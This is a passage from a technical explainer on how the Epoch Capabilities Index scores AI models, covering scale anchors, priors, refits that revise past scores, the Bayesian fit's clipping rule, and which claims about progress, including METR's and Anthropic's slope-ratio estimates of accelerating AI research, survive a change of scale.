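The effect seems small in their data. When they repeated the fit with other anchor benchmarks, the estimated capabilities tended to change very little. Anchoring on a much harder benchmark would change the raw numbers drastically, so they presumably put the fits on a common scale before comparing them. If changing the anchor only relabelled the scale, no differences would then remain, so the small differences they found probably come from the penalty.

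### Priors depend on the scale too

A Bayesian prior has the same property, because it specifies which parameter values are plausible in particular units. Epoch AI's flat priors for capability and difficulty end at 50, so they would be absurd on the published scale, where the seven models of the running example all score above 119. Epoch AI avoids this conflict by setting all its priors on the raw scale.

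The prior for the slopes also favours a particular unit. It is log-normal, so the logarithm of the slope follows a bell curve, and it is centred on a slope of 1. Its standard deviation on the log scale is estimated from the data, with a prior guess of about 0.5. At that guess, a slope one standard deviation above the centre is e^0.5, or about 1.65. Fixing the geometric mean of the slopes at 1 gives them the same centre as the prior, so the estimated standard deviation measures only how much they differ from one another.

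Keeping the same prior but fixing WinoGrande's slope at 1 would break this match. One raw unit in Ho and colleagues' list is about 23.8 ECI points, so WinoGrande's slope is about 0.04 on the ECI scale, compared with 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. If WinoGrande's slope is rescaled to 1, the other two become about 1.9 and 5. A slope of 5 is more than three standard deviations above the prior's centre if the standard deviation is 0.5. The fit would have to pull such slopes down or use a larger estimate of the standard deviation. Estimates for benchmarks with few results would change most, and the relative positions of the AI models tested on them could change.

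Changing a constraint is harmless if researchers do it after the fit, or if the fit has no penalty or prior. Otherwise, they have to convert the penalty or prior along with the parameters. In the second row of the table above, for example, replacing C² with (C + 2)² in the penalty restores P's lead of 0.20. A change of scale must also be able to satisfy the new constraint. Researchers can't set a negative slope to 1, because a positive k can't change the slope's sign.

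Fixing more than two quantities does more than set the scale. *Growing Pains*, which presents a method for extending sets of AI benchmarks, estimates a new benchmark's parameters while holding those of all the earlier anchor questions fixed. This preserves the old scale, but it means new results cannot correct errors in the old questions' relative difficulties.

### The same choices in factor analysis

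The two usual constraints in factor analysis have counterparts in AI scales. The first sets one question's loading to 1, which makes that question a marker item, like WinoGrande. The second sets the factor's variance to 1, which corresponds to using the spread of the AI models as the unit. Psychologists can also require the loadings to average 1, much like the ECI's condition on its slopes.

Merkle and colleagues compared setting the variance to 1 with setting the average loading to 1, using a survey in which 392 people answered seven questions about science and technology. The table shows the loadings of three of the questions and what they would be if "comfort" were the marker.

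| Question | Factor variance of 1 | "Comfort" as marker | Average loading of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 0.60 | 1 | 1.18 |
| Work | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Industry | 0.68 | 1.13 | 1.33 |

Setting the average loading to 1 makes the scale easy to interpret, because a loading above 1 means that a question responds more strongly to the factor than the average question does. A marker's usefulness depends on which question the researcher picks. "Work" would give a less precise unit than "industry", because its loading has a standard error of 0.07, or 21% of its value, compared with 13% for "industry".

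Fixing the scale by constraining an average complicates the priors in a Bayesian model, as Merkle and colleagues point out. If n log slopes have independent normal priors with variance τ², requiring them to sum to zero reduces each variance to τ²(1 − 1/n). The reduction is a third for three questions but only 1.7% for the ECI's 59 benchmarks.

Mathematically equivalent constraints can also perform differently in a numerical search. Merkle and colleagues simulated 500 datasets for each of many questionnaire designs, and the three kinds of constraint nearly always did equally well, except in designs with weak loadings and few answer options. In the worst case, where about 90% of answers fell in the middle category, the software found a usable solution for 13% of datasets with a marker, 33% with averages and 39% with a variance of 1. Benchmark percentages don't have this problem, but a weakly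 informative marker could cause similar trouble in a sparse table of AI scores.

Merkle and colleagues also cite work in which the choice of constraint changed the conclusion about whether two parameters are equal. Suppose researchers estimate benchmark slopes separately for open and closed AI models to test whether the slopes are equal in both groups. Another benchmark is twice as steep as WinoGrande among the open models and four times as steep among the closed ones. If WinoGrande is the marker, its slope is fixed at 1 in both groups, and the other benchmark's slope doubles from 2 to 4. If the other benchmark is the marker, WinoGrande's slope halves from 0.5 to 0.25. The estimates show only that the ratio of the two slopes differs between the groups, and the choice of marker determines which benchmark's slope appears to change.

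## How past scores move when the index is refitted

The zero and unit convert estimated capabilities into published scores, but the estimates also change, because each refit estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes again from a larger table of results. Epoch AI warns in its FAQ that ECI values "may shift slightly even for models whose data have not changed". Between an early edition of the index and the edition of 1 September 2026, about two thirds of the scores that can be compared moved by less than a point, but two moved by more than five.

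### How a new result changes an old score

Suppose two AI models with well-established capabilities have taken a hard benchmark. Q, with capability C = 2, scored 27%, and R, with C = 3, scored 50%. These results give the benchmark a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 1. A third model, P, scored 73%, which puts it 1 unit above the benchmark's difficulty, at C = 4.

Then a new model, S, scores 88% on the same benchmark. Its other results put it at C = 4, where the old difficulty and slope predict only 73%. The refit responds in three steps:

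1. The logarithms of the odds for Q, R and S are −1, 0 and 2. With equal weights, the straight line closest to these three values has a slope of 1.5 and crosses zero at C = 2.78. The benchmark's slope therefore rises from 1 to 1.5, and its difficulty falls from 3 to 2.78.
2. P's 73% still means that α(C − D) is 1. But P's capability is now 2.78 + 1/1.5, or 3.44, instead of 4.
3. P and another model, T, both scored 50% on a second benchmark, and P was the only guide to its difficulty. That difficulty falls from 4 to 3.44, and T falls with it, although T never took the first benchmark.

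Nobody tested P or T again. A real fit is less fragile, because P's score also helps to determine the first benchmark's difficulty, and P's results on other benchmarks limit how far P can move. But every correction still spreads from one model to the next through the connections that make it possible to compare models without a common benchmark.

Some of these corrections have a likely direction. Ho and colleagues suspect that the fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. If so, the difficulty estimates should fall as stronger models take these benchmarks, and so should the capability estimates of models whose high estimates depend on them. When one of those models is a reference model, its published score stays fixed and the other scores move instead, following the error formula for reference models.

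### Separating a new scale from new positions

A list of changed scores doesn't reveal whether the models changed places or only the scale changed. A regression can separate the two. Take all the AI models that appear in both editions and find the values of a and k that best fit

new score = a + k × old score + residual.

If a refit had changed only the zero and the unit, every model's new score would exactly equal the affine part, a + k × old score. Subtracting a and dividing by k would then restore all the old scores. The residuals are changes in the models' relative positions, which shifting and rescaling the scores cannot undo.

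The models should be the same systems, run with the same settings, in both editions. Errors in the old scores pull the estimate of k down, so it also helps to regress the old scores on the new ones and invert the result, which gives a second estimate that errs upward.

### The early edition against September 2026

The method works on two real editions of the ECI, Epoch AI's early edition and the Epoch AI edition of 1 September 2026. Both predate the Bayesian fit. They have 93 models in common for which the early edition lists only one reasoning setting. The regression for these 93 gives

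new score = 1.0473 × old score − 5.58.

The reverse regression gives a slope of 1.055, so errors in the old scores make little difference. The scale stretched by about 5%. Models that previously scored below 120 fell by 0.7 points on average, those between 120 and 130 rose by 0.3, and those above 130 rose by 1.3.

The table splits the change for eight of the models into the part that comes from the line and the residual.

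| AI model | Early edition | September 2026 | Change | From the line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 84.51 | 87.28 | +2.77 | −1.58 | +4.35 |
| Vicuna-13B | 99.94 | 93.91 | −6.03 | −0.85 | −5.18 |
| Llama 2-70B | 116.83 | 113.57 | −3.26 | −0.05 | −3.21 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.69 | 126.19 | +0.50 | +0.37 | +0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.00 | 130.00 | 0 | +0.57 | −0.57 |
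| Kimi K2 | 134.87 | 140.58 | +5.71 | +0.80 | +4.91 |
| GPT-4.1 | 136.25 | 137.54 | +1.29 | +0.87 | +0.42 |
| Grok 4 | 145.90 | 146.91 | +1.01 | +1.33 | −0.32 |

The line accounts for 99.2% of the variation in the new scores, mostly because the models range so widely, from 85 points to 146. It explains only about 22% of the sum of the squared revisions, so most of the movement between these editions was a change in relative positions. The typical residual is 1.3 points, and three models (Vicuna-13B, Kimi K2 and Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B) contribute 44% of the sum of the squared residuals.

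Vicuna-13B and Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B are small, weak models that Epoch AI had never measured precisely. Their September intervals are 21 and 36 points wide, and each contains that model's old score converted to the new scale. The change for Moonshot's Kimi K2 is more surprising, because its converted old score of 135.7 lies below its whole September interval of 137.4 to 142.4. It was behind GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 in the early edition and ahead of both in September. Its early results included 33% on OTIS Mock AIME and 2% on FrontierMath, so results on other kinds of benchmark may have raised its score later.

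The 5% stretch can't come from a new choice of unit, because both editions put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The regression line takes an old score of 130 to 130.6 and 150 to 151.5, so the two reference models fell behind the typical model by about 0.6 and 1.5 points. Since their published scores are fixed, most of the other models above 130 rose instead.

GPT-5's score fell in relative terms even though it was redefined from medium effort to the best of all settings, which should have raised it. One possible explanation is that the early edition overestimated the difficulty of new benchmarks. GPT-5 was among the few models with a substantial score on FrontierMath when that edition came out, so correcting that benchmark's difficulty downward could lower its score the most.

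### Revisions on record

Several leading models have had more than one published ECI score within a year. The first value for o1 in the following table comes from Epoch AI's analysis of the 2024 acceleration, which used data up to December 2025. Lee gives the first value for GPT-6 Astra and the second for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| AI model | First value | Later values |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 142.3 | 142.7 (1 September 2026) |
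| GPT-5.5 Pro | 160 (June 2026) | 161.3, then 161.7 (1 September 2026) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161 | 162.5 (1 September 2026) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 (1 September 2026) | 162 (after Astra's release in September) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 (after its release in September) | 169 (November 2026) |

Some of these values are rounded to whole points, so GPT-5.5 Pro's total rise could be from 1.2 to 2.2 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's could be as small as 0.4.

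All five models' scores rose. This could be a coincidence, or each model could have gained from its own new results, but a single cause could also explain some of the rises. For example, if GPT-5's raw capability fell by 0.04 units, a score of 160 would become 161.5 and a score of 161 would become 162.6. These are close to the September values for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5. Two models are too few to show that this happened, but a regression on the full June edition could test it. In its FAQ, Epoch AI attributes revisions in general to the joint fit and does not discuss individual models.

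Revisions of this size matter when someone compares scores from different editions. The trend that Epoch AI fitted to the leading reasoning models in September reaches 168 points in mid-November. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, which Bogaart and colleagues describe as above the trend from before Astra. But Astra, the same system in both editions, scored about 3 points higher in November than in September. Comparing Fable 5.2's November score with the September trend could therefore overstate its lead, unless the trend is refitted to the November scores.

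### Four causes besides the estimator

New AI models affect old scores the way model S did in the example, by changing the estimated difficulties and slopes of the benchmarks they are tested on. New models arrive almost every week, so they probably cause many of the small revisions.

Adding benchmarks can cause larger changes in past scores. The index grew from 39 benchmarks in the early edition to 41 by June 2026, according to Epoch AI's overview, and its current fit uses 59. A new benchmark adds a result for every model tested on it, and the score of a model whose earlier results came mostly from mathematics may shift if the model is much better or worse at other things. Dropping a benchmark removes results and may also remove a link between two groups of models.

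Corrections to a model's results matter most when that model is a reference for the scale. The website Aigazine reported that Epoch AI had fixed a bug in the scoring of GPT-5. In the early edition of the index, GPT-5 at medium effort was fixed at 150 points, so correcting its results would have moved the other models' scores instead of its own.

The fourth cause is the move to one score per AI model, which Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method* described as a way to simplify comparisons. Fourteen models had separate scores for several settings in the early edition. Excluding GPT-5, their scores rose by an average of 2.2 points from their best early setting to September. The scores of six models in the same range with only one early setting rose by the same average, so combining settings had no visible effect overall.

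That comparison is rough, because some of the six may have had results at other settings added later, and the changes varied widely between models. The five Claude models with several settings gained 3.2 points on average, compared with 1.6 for the other eight models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 142.5 to 146.9. Combining the settings may have raised the Claude models' scores in particular, or the newer benchmarks may have suited them.

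Deliberately changing the reference models would be a fifth cause. At launch, Epoch AI described a "rough plan" to keep both reference scores as it added benchmarks, but it says in its FAQ that it may revisit them. Such a change could move every published score by many points, but it would be harmless if nothing else changed, because all the residuals would be zero.

### From least squares to a Bayesian fit

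The Bayesian fit of November 2026 keeps the response equation but treats the gaps between predicted and observed scores differently. Barry's two reasons for the change are that it gives better estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between AI models. Neither reason implies that the old central estimates were wrong, but the new method can still change them.

| | Penalised least squares | Bayesian fit |
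|---|---|---|
| Aim | Smallest squared gaps, plus a penalty on extreme values | Range of parameter values that are plausible given the scores and the priors |
| Noise in the scores | The same for every result | Different for each benchmark, and smaller near 0% and 100% |
| Capabilities and difficulties | Penalty pulls them towards zero | Flat priors between −50 and 50 |
| Published score | Best-fitting value | Mean of the plausible values |
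| 90% interval | From repeated fits to resampled data | From the 5th to the 95th percentile of the draws |

The treatment of noise changes how much weight each result gets. Epoch AI gives each benchmark its own noise level σ_b, the standard deviation of scores around an expected score of 50%. At an expected score μ, the standard deviation is

2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ)).

With σ_b = 0.1, scores typically miss the prediction by 10 percentage points in the middle of the curve, by 4.4 points where the expected score is 95%, and by 2 points where it is 99%.

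Suppose two benchmarks have the same difficulty and slope, but one has a noise level of 0.05 and the other 0.15. An AI model's score on the precise benchmark implies a capability of 2.0, and its score on the noisy one implies 2.2. Least squares gives the two results about equal weight, so its estimate is 2.10. The Bayesian fit weights results by the inverse square of the noise level, so the precise benchmark gets about nine times as much weight and the estimate is 2.02. The difference of 0.08 raw units is about 2 points on the published scale.

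Results near the ends of the curve also gain influence in the Bayesian fit. Under least squares, a result with an expected score of 95% carries 3.6% as much information about capability as one with an expected score of 50%. This is because a gap of one percentage point counts the same everywhere, but it takes a much larger change in capability to produce that gap near the top. In the Bayesian fit with σ_b = 0.1, the figure is about 27%, because the noise is smaller near the ends and a small gap is therefore more informative. Old, nearly saturated benchmarks therefore affect the leading models' scores more than they did under least squares.

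Reporting the mean can move a score even if the range of plausible values stays the same. The mean of a distribution with a long lower tail usually lies below its best-fitting value. Models near Claude 3.5 Sonnet, many of which had lopsided intervals of this kind in September, could thus lose some tenths of a point or more. For GPT-4o (May 2024), the best-fitting score was 128.8, but the midpoint of the interval was only 127.4. (The Bayesian fit need not produce the same shape, since the September intervals came from 500 resampled datasets.)

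The size of the combined effect on published scores is still unknown. Astra's rise from 166 to 169 can't be used to measure it, because the table of results also grew between September and November, and a model released in September would have gained new results of its own. Isolating the effect of the method would require running both estimators on the same table and regressing one set of scores on the other.

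### Perfect scores and the clipping rule

The Bayesian fit uses a beta distribution to describe how observed scores scatter around the expected score. This distribution suits percentages because it covers only values between 0 and 1. But it cannot handle a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI clips all scores to between 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting.

Tim H (2026) claims in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of 99.9% as the clipping value affects the ECI. His LessWrong post of 17 November contains only this title and a link to his own site. It has no figures for the effect and no comment from Epoch AI.

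The formula for the beta distribution explains why the rule can matter. Epoch AI's version has the two parameters μφ and (1 − μ)φ, where φ = (1 − 4σ_b²)/(4σ_b²), which is 24 for a noise level of 0.1. Write y for the recorded score. In the logarithm of the probability density, the only term that contains both y and the expected score μ is

μφ × ln(y/(1 − y)).

The recorded score affects the estimated capability through the natural logarithm of its odds, which is 4.6 for 99%, 6.9 for 99.9% and 9.2 for 99.99%. These scores differ by less than one percentage point, but each extra nine adds about 2.3 to the logarithm. The logarithm grows without limit as the value at which scores are clipped approaches 100%.

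In an invented example, an AI model scores 50% on four benchmarks of equal difficulty. On a fifth benchmark, 30 ECI points easier, its expected score is 95.3%, but it scores 100%. All five benchmarks have a slope of 0.1 per ECI point and a noise level of 0.1, and their difficulties and slopes stay fixed. The table shows how much the perfect score raises the best estimate of the model's capability above the value implied by the other four benchmarks.

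| Perfect score recorded as | Rise under least squares | Rise under the beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.07 points | 0.4 points |
| 99.9% | 0.08 points | 1.3 points |
| 99.99% | 0.08 points | 2.0 points |

The perfect score has little effect under least squares, and the choice of clip has even less. Under the beta distribution, each extra nine in the clip adds about 0.8 points. Benchmark results can't show which row is right, because a benchmark with 50 questions allows no score between 98% and 100%, so 99%, 99.9% and 99.99% are equally good records of a perfect result.

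This sensitivity is awkward because a score near the ceiling should be only a rough guide to how capable a model is. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a toy model of FrontierMath's hardest tier, in which a score of 50% would place an AI model at 161.6 ± 0.75 ECI points and a score of 95% would place it at 176 ± 4.

The lower clip has the opposite effect, because recording a 0% closer to zero further lowers a weak model's estimated capability. Scores at or near zero are common on hard benchmarks. In the early edition, seven models have FrontierMath scores that round to 0%, including two versions of GPT-4o.

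The effect on published scores also depends on how much the reference models, GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, move. Suppose that, before rescaling, a clip closer to 100% raises Claude Fable 5.2, at 174 points, by the equivalent of 1 point, raises GPT-5 by 0.5 points, and leaves Claude 3.5 Sonnet unchanged. At 174 points, rescaling subtracts 2.2 times GPT-5's rise, or 1.1 points, so Fable 5.2's published score falls by 0.1 points. A model at 174 with no perfect scores would fall by the full 1.1 points, because the new clip would not raise its own estimate.

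## Which claims about progress survive a change of scale

A published score can change because the scale has a new zero or unit, or because a refit moved the AI models relative to one another. The first kind of change doesn't affect many claims about progress, because the zero and unit cancel out. Measurement theory has a simple test for recognising such claims.

### The test

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by the transformations that preserve their information. A scale like Celsius, whose zero and unit are both conventions, is an interval scale, and its admissible transformations are the affine ones with a positive k. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) gave the test for meaningfulness its usual form: a numerical statement is meaningful if no admissible transformation can change whether it is true.

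"Today is twice as warm as yesterday" fails this test, because 20 °C is twice 10 °C but 68 °F is not twice 50 °F. "The temperature rose twice as much today as yesterday" passes. Meaningful claims can still be false. "GPT-4 is more capable than GPT-5" passes because it is false on every admissible scale.

The table applies the test to claims about AI models, using the earlier conversion, in which one raw unit equals 23.8 ECI points and a raw score of zero corresponds to 86.9 ECI points.

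| Claim | On the ECI scale | On the raw scale | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-high is more capable than o1-high | 150 > 141.2 | 2.65 > 2.28 | Yes |
| o1-high covers 65% of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5-high | 16.2/25.0 | 0.68/1.05 | Yes |
| Progress became 1.85 times as fast | 15.5/8.3 | 0.65/0.35 | Yes |
| The trend changed in April 2024 | April 2024 | April 2024 | Yes |
| A model at 170 is 13% more capable than one at 150 | 170/150 = 1.13 | 3.49/2.65 = 1.32 | No |
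| The best score rises by 15 points a year | 15 | 0.63 | Only with the anchors stated |

The 13% depends on where Epoch AI put the zero. If it had set its reference models at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, the two models being compared would score 70 and 50, a difference of 40%.

The yearly gain depends on the scale's unit but not its zero. Epoch AI calls absolute slopes of the ECI meaningless and tells readers to look at relative changes in slope. But an absolute slope does have meaning once the anchors are stated. A gain of fifteen points a year is three quarters of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, and that ratio is the same on any affine version of the scale.

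### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's claim that progress became about 90% faster survives a change of scale because it is a ratio of two slopes. For this analysis, Epoch AI refitted the index with looser inclusion rules, which added more models from before 2023. The data cover 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which had the highest score to date when they were released. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to these 17 scores, tried 5,000 dates for the join and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest squared errors.

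The slope is 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. The ratio is 1.85, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1. The date is also uncertain, with an interval from March 2023 to August 2024.

The evidence for a change of slope also survives a change of scale. Epoch AI compared the two lines with a single line using the Akaike information criterion, which falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better. The value was 43.6 for the two lines and 48.8 for the single line. In raw units both values would be about 108 lower, but the comparison depends only on their difference, which would still be 5.2.

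Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) extends the comparison to eight kinds of curve, judged by how well they predict later data. All eight have a free intercept. The exponential, for example, is y = a + b·e^(ct), and a change of scale alters a and b but not the growth rate c. Without the intercept a, the curve would grow by a fixed percentage each year, and its fit would depend on the choice of zero.

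Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted the ECI best. In the edition of 1 September 2026, Epoch AI puts their slopes at 14 and 6 points a year, and the ratio of the unrounded slopes is about 2.2. This ratio differs from 1.85 because Epoch AI divided the models by type instead of by date and left out those from before 2023. A change of zero or unit could not have caused the difference.

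The April 2026 report also contains a separate mathematics index, which Epoch AI rescaled to the ECI's reference scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The two indexes still have different units, because a point is a twentieth of the distance between these models in mathematics on the first and in general capability on the ECI. A gain of 15 points a year on both would therefore not mean equal progress, but the slope ratios can be compared directly. On a fourth measure, based on WeirdML, Epoch AI found no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models.

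### From points to months

Analysts often convert a gap in ECI points into time. If T is the trend value on an AI model's release date, E the model's score and b the slope of the trend in points a year, the model is

12 × (T − E)/b

months behind the frontier. A new zero cancels in T − E, and a new unit multiplies the numerator and the denominator equally.

For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 Pro 0813 model on 13 August 2026, and it scored 155.2 in the September edition. The trend for reasoning models was at 164.5 on that day and rising by 14.2 points a year, so the model was 9.3 points, or 7.9 months, behind the trend. The 90% interval for its score, 153.5 to 157.2, corresponds to a lag of about six to nine months, before allowing for uncertainty in the trend.

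The frontier can also be defined by released models instead of the trend line. The first to score at least as high was OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, which gives a lag of 6.2 months. But GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December, missed that mark by only 0.1 points. If a refit put it at or above that mark, the lag would become eight months. Both ways of measuring the lag pass the test, but the second can jump after a tiny revision to the scores.

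Converting points into months also requires the rate of progress that applied at the time. Five points correspond to about four months on the reasoning trend and more than nine months on the older trend.

### Anthropic's slope ratios

Anthropic uses its own version of the index, the AECI, to check whether its models are improving faster than before. The online summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that the version in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview combined Epoch AI's public data with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks and covered about 300 models. Few results connect the two sets, so the scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores. A slope ratio does not depend on that comparability, because both slopes come from the same scale.

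It does need a date at which to divide the trend. Anthropic tried three:

| Trend divided at | Earlier slope, points a year | Later slope, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The last ratio is much less reliable than the others because Opus 4.6 came out shortly before Mythos Preview. If the later line covers two months, an error of one point in the final score changes its slope by 6 points a year and the ratio by about 0.4. Over a full year, the same error would change the ratio by only 0.06. Mythos Preview's score was also unusually uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

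METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, is the result of eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. Its main measurement, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The data include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October.

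METR's less precise overall judgement is that progress on well-specified tasks is around twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Different analysis choices gave AECI ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's own recent figures were somewhat lower, at least 1.5 in the system card of Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in that of a Haiku model, according to the newsletter thezvi. According to Globaia, METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer unreleased models.

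A slope ratio depends on the baseline period as much as a slope depends on the anchors. METR's baseline period starts in March 2024, around when Epoch AI's trend became 1.85 times as steep. If Anthropic's models followed that trend, their latest pace, which is about twice their pace in the baseline period, would be about 3.5 times their pace before the 2024 change.

A slope ratio also doesn't identify a cause. Anthropic attributed the steeper trend at Mythos Preview to human research. METR guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but it bases that estimate on other evidence. METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

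### What does not cancel

Changing the zero and unit for all scores does not affect the ratio of two slopes, but a refit usually also changes the models' relative positions, which can change the ratio. Suppose the best models scored 110, 120 and 140 at two-year intervals. Progress went from 5 points a year to 10, a ratio of 2. If a refit raises the middle score by two points, to 122, and leaves the others unchanged, the slopes become 6 and 9, and the ratio falls to 1.5.

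The set of models matters in a similar way. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR considers two explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do. If the first is right, part of the measured acceleration comes from an error in the starting point.

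A different response curve can change the ratio much more. As shown earlier, re-expressing capability as e^C or 1 − e^(−C), with a matching curve, leaves every predicted score the same. Take a steady gain of 15 ECI points a year for 19 months, followed by 28.5 points a year for 12 months, and convert it to those scales:

| Scale | Average later pace ÷ average earlier pace | Slope just after the change ÷ slope just before |
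|---|---|---|
| C | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| e^C | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| 1 − e^(−C) | 0.65 | 1.9 |

On the last scale, average progress has slowed by a third. But the slope suddenly changes by the same factor on all three scales, because any smooth transformation stretches the scale equally just before and just after the change. A sharp break is therefore much better evidence of acceleration than a higher average pace.

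Real data rarely show whether a break is sharp. Epoch AI's 17 record scores left the date of the break uncertain by 17 months, and in the April report several smoothly accelerating curves predicted the ECI about as well as the two straight lines. The forum essay *General capability* objects more broadly that modelling assumptions determine the intervals of the ECI, and that benchmarks depend on the models they measure. A slope ratio does not depend on the zero or the unit, but its size is still open to this objection.

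Some arguments also infer more from the ratio than the scale can support. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from a doubling of capability progress and infers that better algorithms must be arriving two to three times as fast. Assuming that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, she then squares this number and gets a four- to ninefold speed-up of labour. The first step treats capability as effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by gains from better algorithms. This works for the AECI only if equal steps on the index correspond to equal multiples of effective compute. If they do not, the first step introduces an error that squaring enlarges.

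### Time horizons as a unit

An outside quantity with a unit of its own can make the scale easier to interpret. Ho and colleagues used METR's time horizons for this. They fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The result, with the horizon in minutes, is

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

The earlier figure of one doubling about every 4.5 ECI points, close to Epoch AI's figure of five, comes from this. In ECI points E, the same formula is e^(0.155E − 18.05). The constants change with the scale, so the predicted horizon stays the same.

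The formula accounted for 85% of the variation in log horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. The next table compares its predictions with METR's measurements, which Epoch AI lists with intervals. (METR tested o1, o3 and GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, while the predictions use the capabilities for high effort.)

| AI model | ECI points, converted | Predicted horizon, minutes | Measured horizon, minutes |
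|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.0 | 3.8 | 5.4 (2.5–9.7) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | 8.2 | 18.7 (9.5–34.4) |
| o1 | 141.2 | 46 | 39 (18–84) |
| o3 | 146.7 | 108 | 91 (46–163) |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 181 | 137 (67–271) |

Four of the five predictions lie within METR's intervals. The exception is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ECI's lower reference model, whose measured horizon is more than twice the prediction. The measured horizon grew 7.4-fold from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, which is 2.9 doublings in 20 ECI points, or one every 6.9 points.

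The choice between these rates has little effect on estimates for models near GPT-5 but a large effect at the top of the scale. For Claude Fable 5.2, at 174 points, the formula gives a horizon of 125 hours. Starting from GPT-5's measured horizon, doubling every five points gives 64 hours, and doubling every 6.9 points gives 25. These estimates are hard to check against measurements because, as Globaia notes, METR considers its results above 16 hours less reliable.

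Small errors in capability grow in the same way. Ho and colleagues convert their projection of about 4.4 raw units for October 2028 into a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their formula gives 11 weeks for 4.4 units and nearly 17 for 4.5, so rounding may explain much of the discrepancy.

The time horizon thus helps readers interpret a point on the capability scale in terms of tasks, but it does not make the capability estimates more accurate. If a refit mistakenly raises an AI model's capability estimate, the formula raises its predicted horizon too. The horizon is also based on METR's own set of tasks, and its relation to the capability scale may change as developers improve some skills faster than others.

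### Absolute scores in forecasts and policies

Epoch AI's trend in the September edition reaches 169.95 points on 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval from 166.2 to 176.4. These figures have a definite meaning only relative to the scale's anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The trend puts the best model on that date about twice as far above Claude 3.5 Sonnet as GPT-5 is, with an interval from 1.8 to 2.3 times.

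The relative version protects the forecast if Epoch AI changes the two reference scores. Suppose a forecasting question is whether any AI model will reach 175 points by a certain date. If Epoch AI reset its reference models to 100 and 200, GPT-5 would immediately pass 175, and the question would resolve as "yes" without any progress. Its terms should therefore specify the reference scores and what happens if they change. They should also specify which edition counts, because the relative version doesn't protect against a refit that moves the models relative to one another.

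A policy threshold has the same weakness, with greater consequences. A rule written in June 2026 for models above 161 points would not have covered GPT-5.5 Pro, which then scored 160. By September its score was 161.7, so the rule would have applied to a model that had been on sale since April. A company could not have known on the release date whether its model fell under the rule.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold based on the rate of capability progress rather than an absolute score. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI must be a plausible cause of the acceleration. The first condition is a ratio of rates, so Anthropic can change the zero and unit of its index without moving the threshold.

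Whether Anthropic has crossed it is harder to decide. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. But the interval around the AECI ratio of 1.9 extends well to either side of 2, and the ratio is only 1.4 when all developers' models are included. The policy also refers to the fastest sustained earlier rate, whereas the AECI ratio uses the rate fitted to the whole earlier period. If progress was faster than the fitted rate for part of that period, the policy's ratio is lower than 1.9.

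## Keeping scores comparable between editions

Each refit of an index produces new capability estimates on its own raw scale. Before readers can compare them with the previous edition's, the publisher has to link the two scales. To do this, it uses AI models or benchmarks that appear in both fits to estimate the constant a and the multiplier k that convert the new values to the old scale.

### The mean/sigma method

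The simplest linking method uses the mean and the standard deviation (sigma) of the common models:

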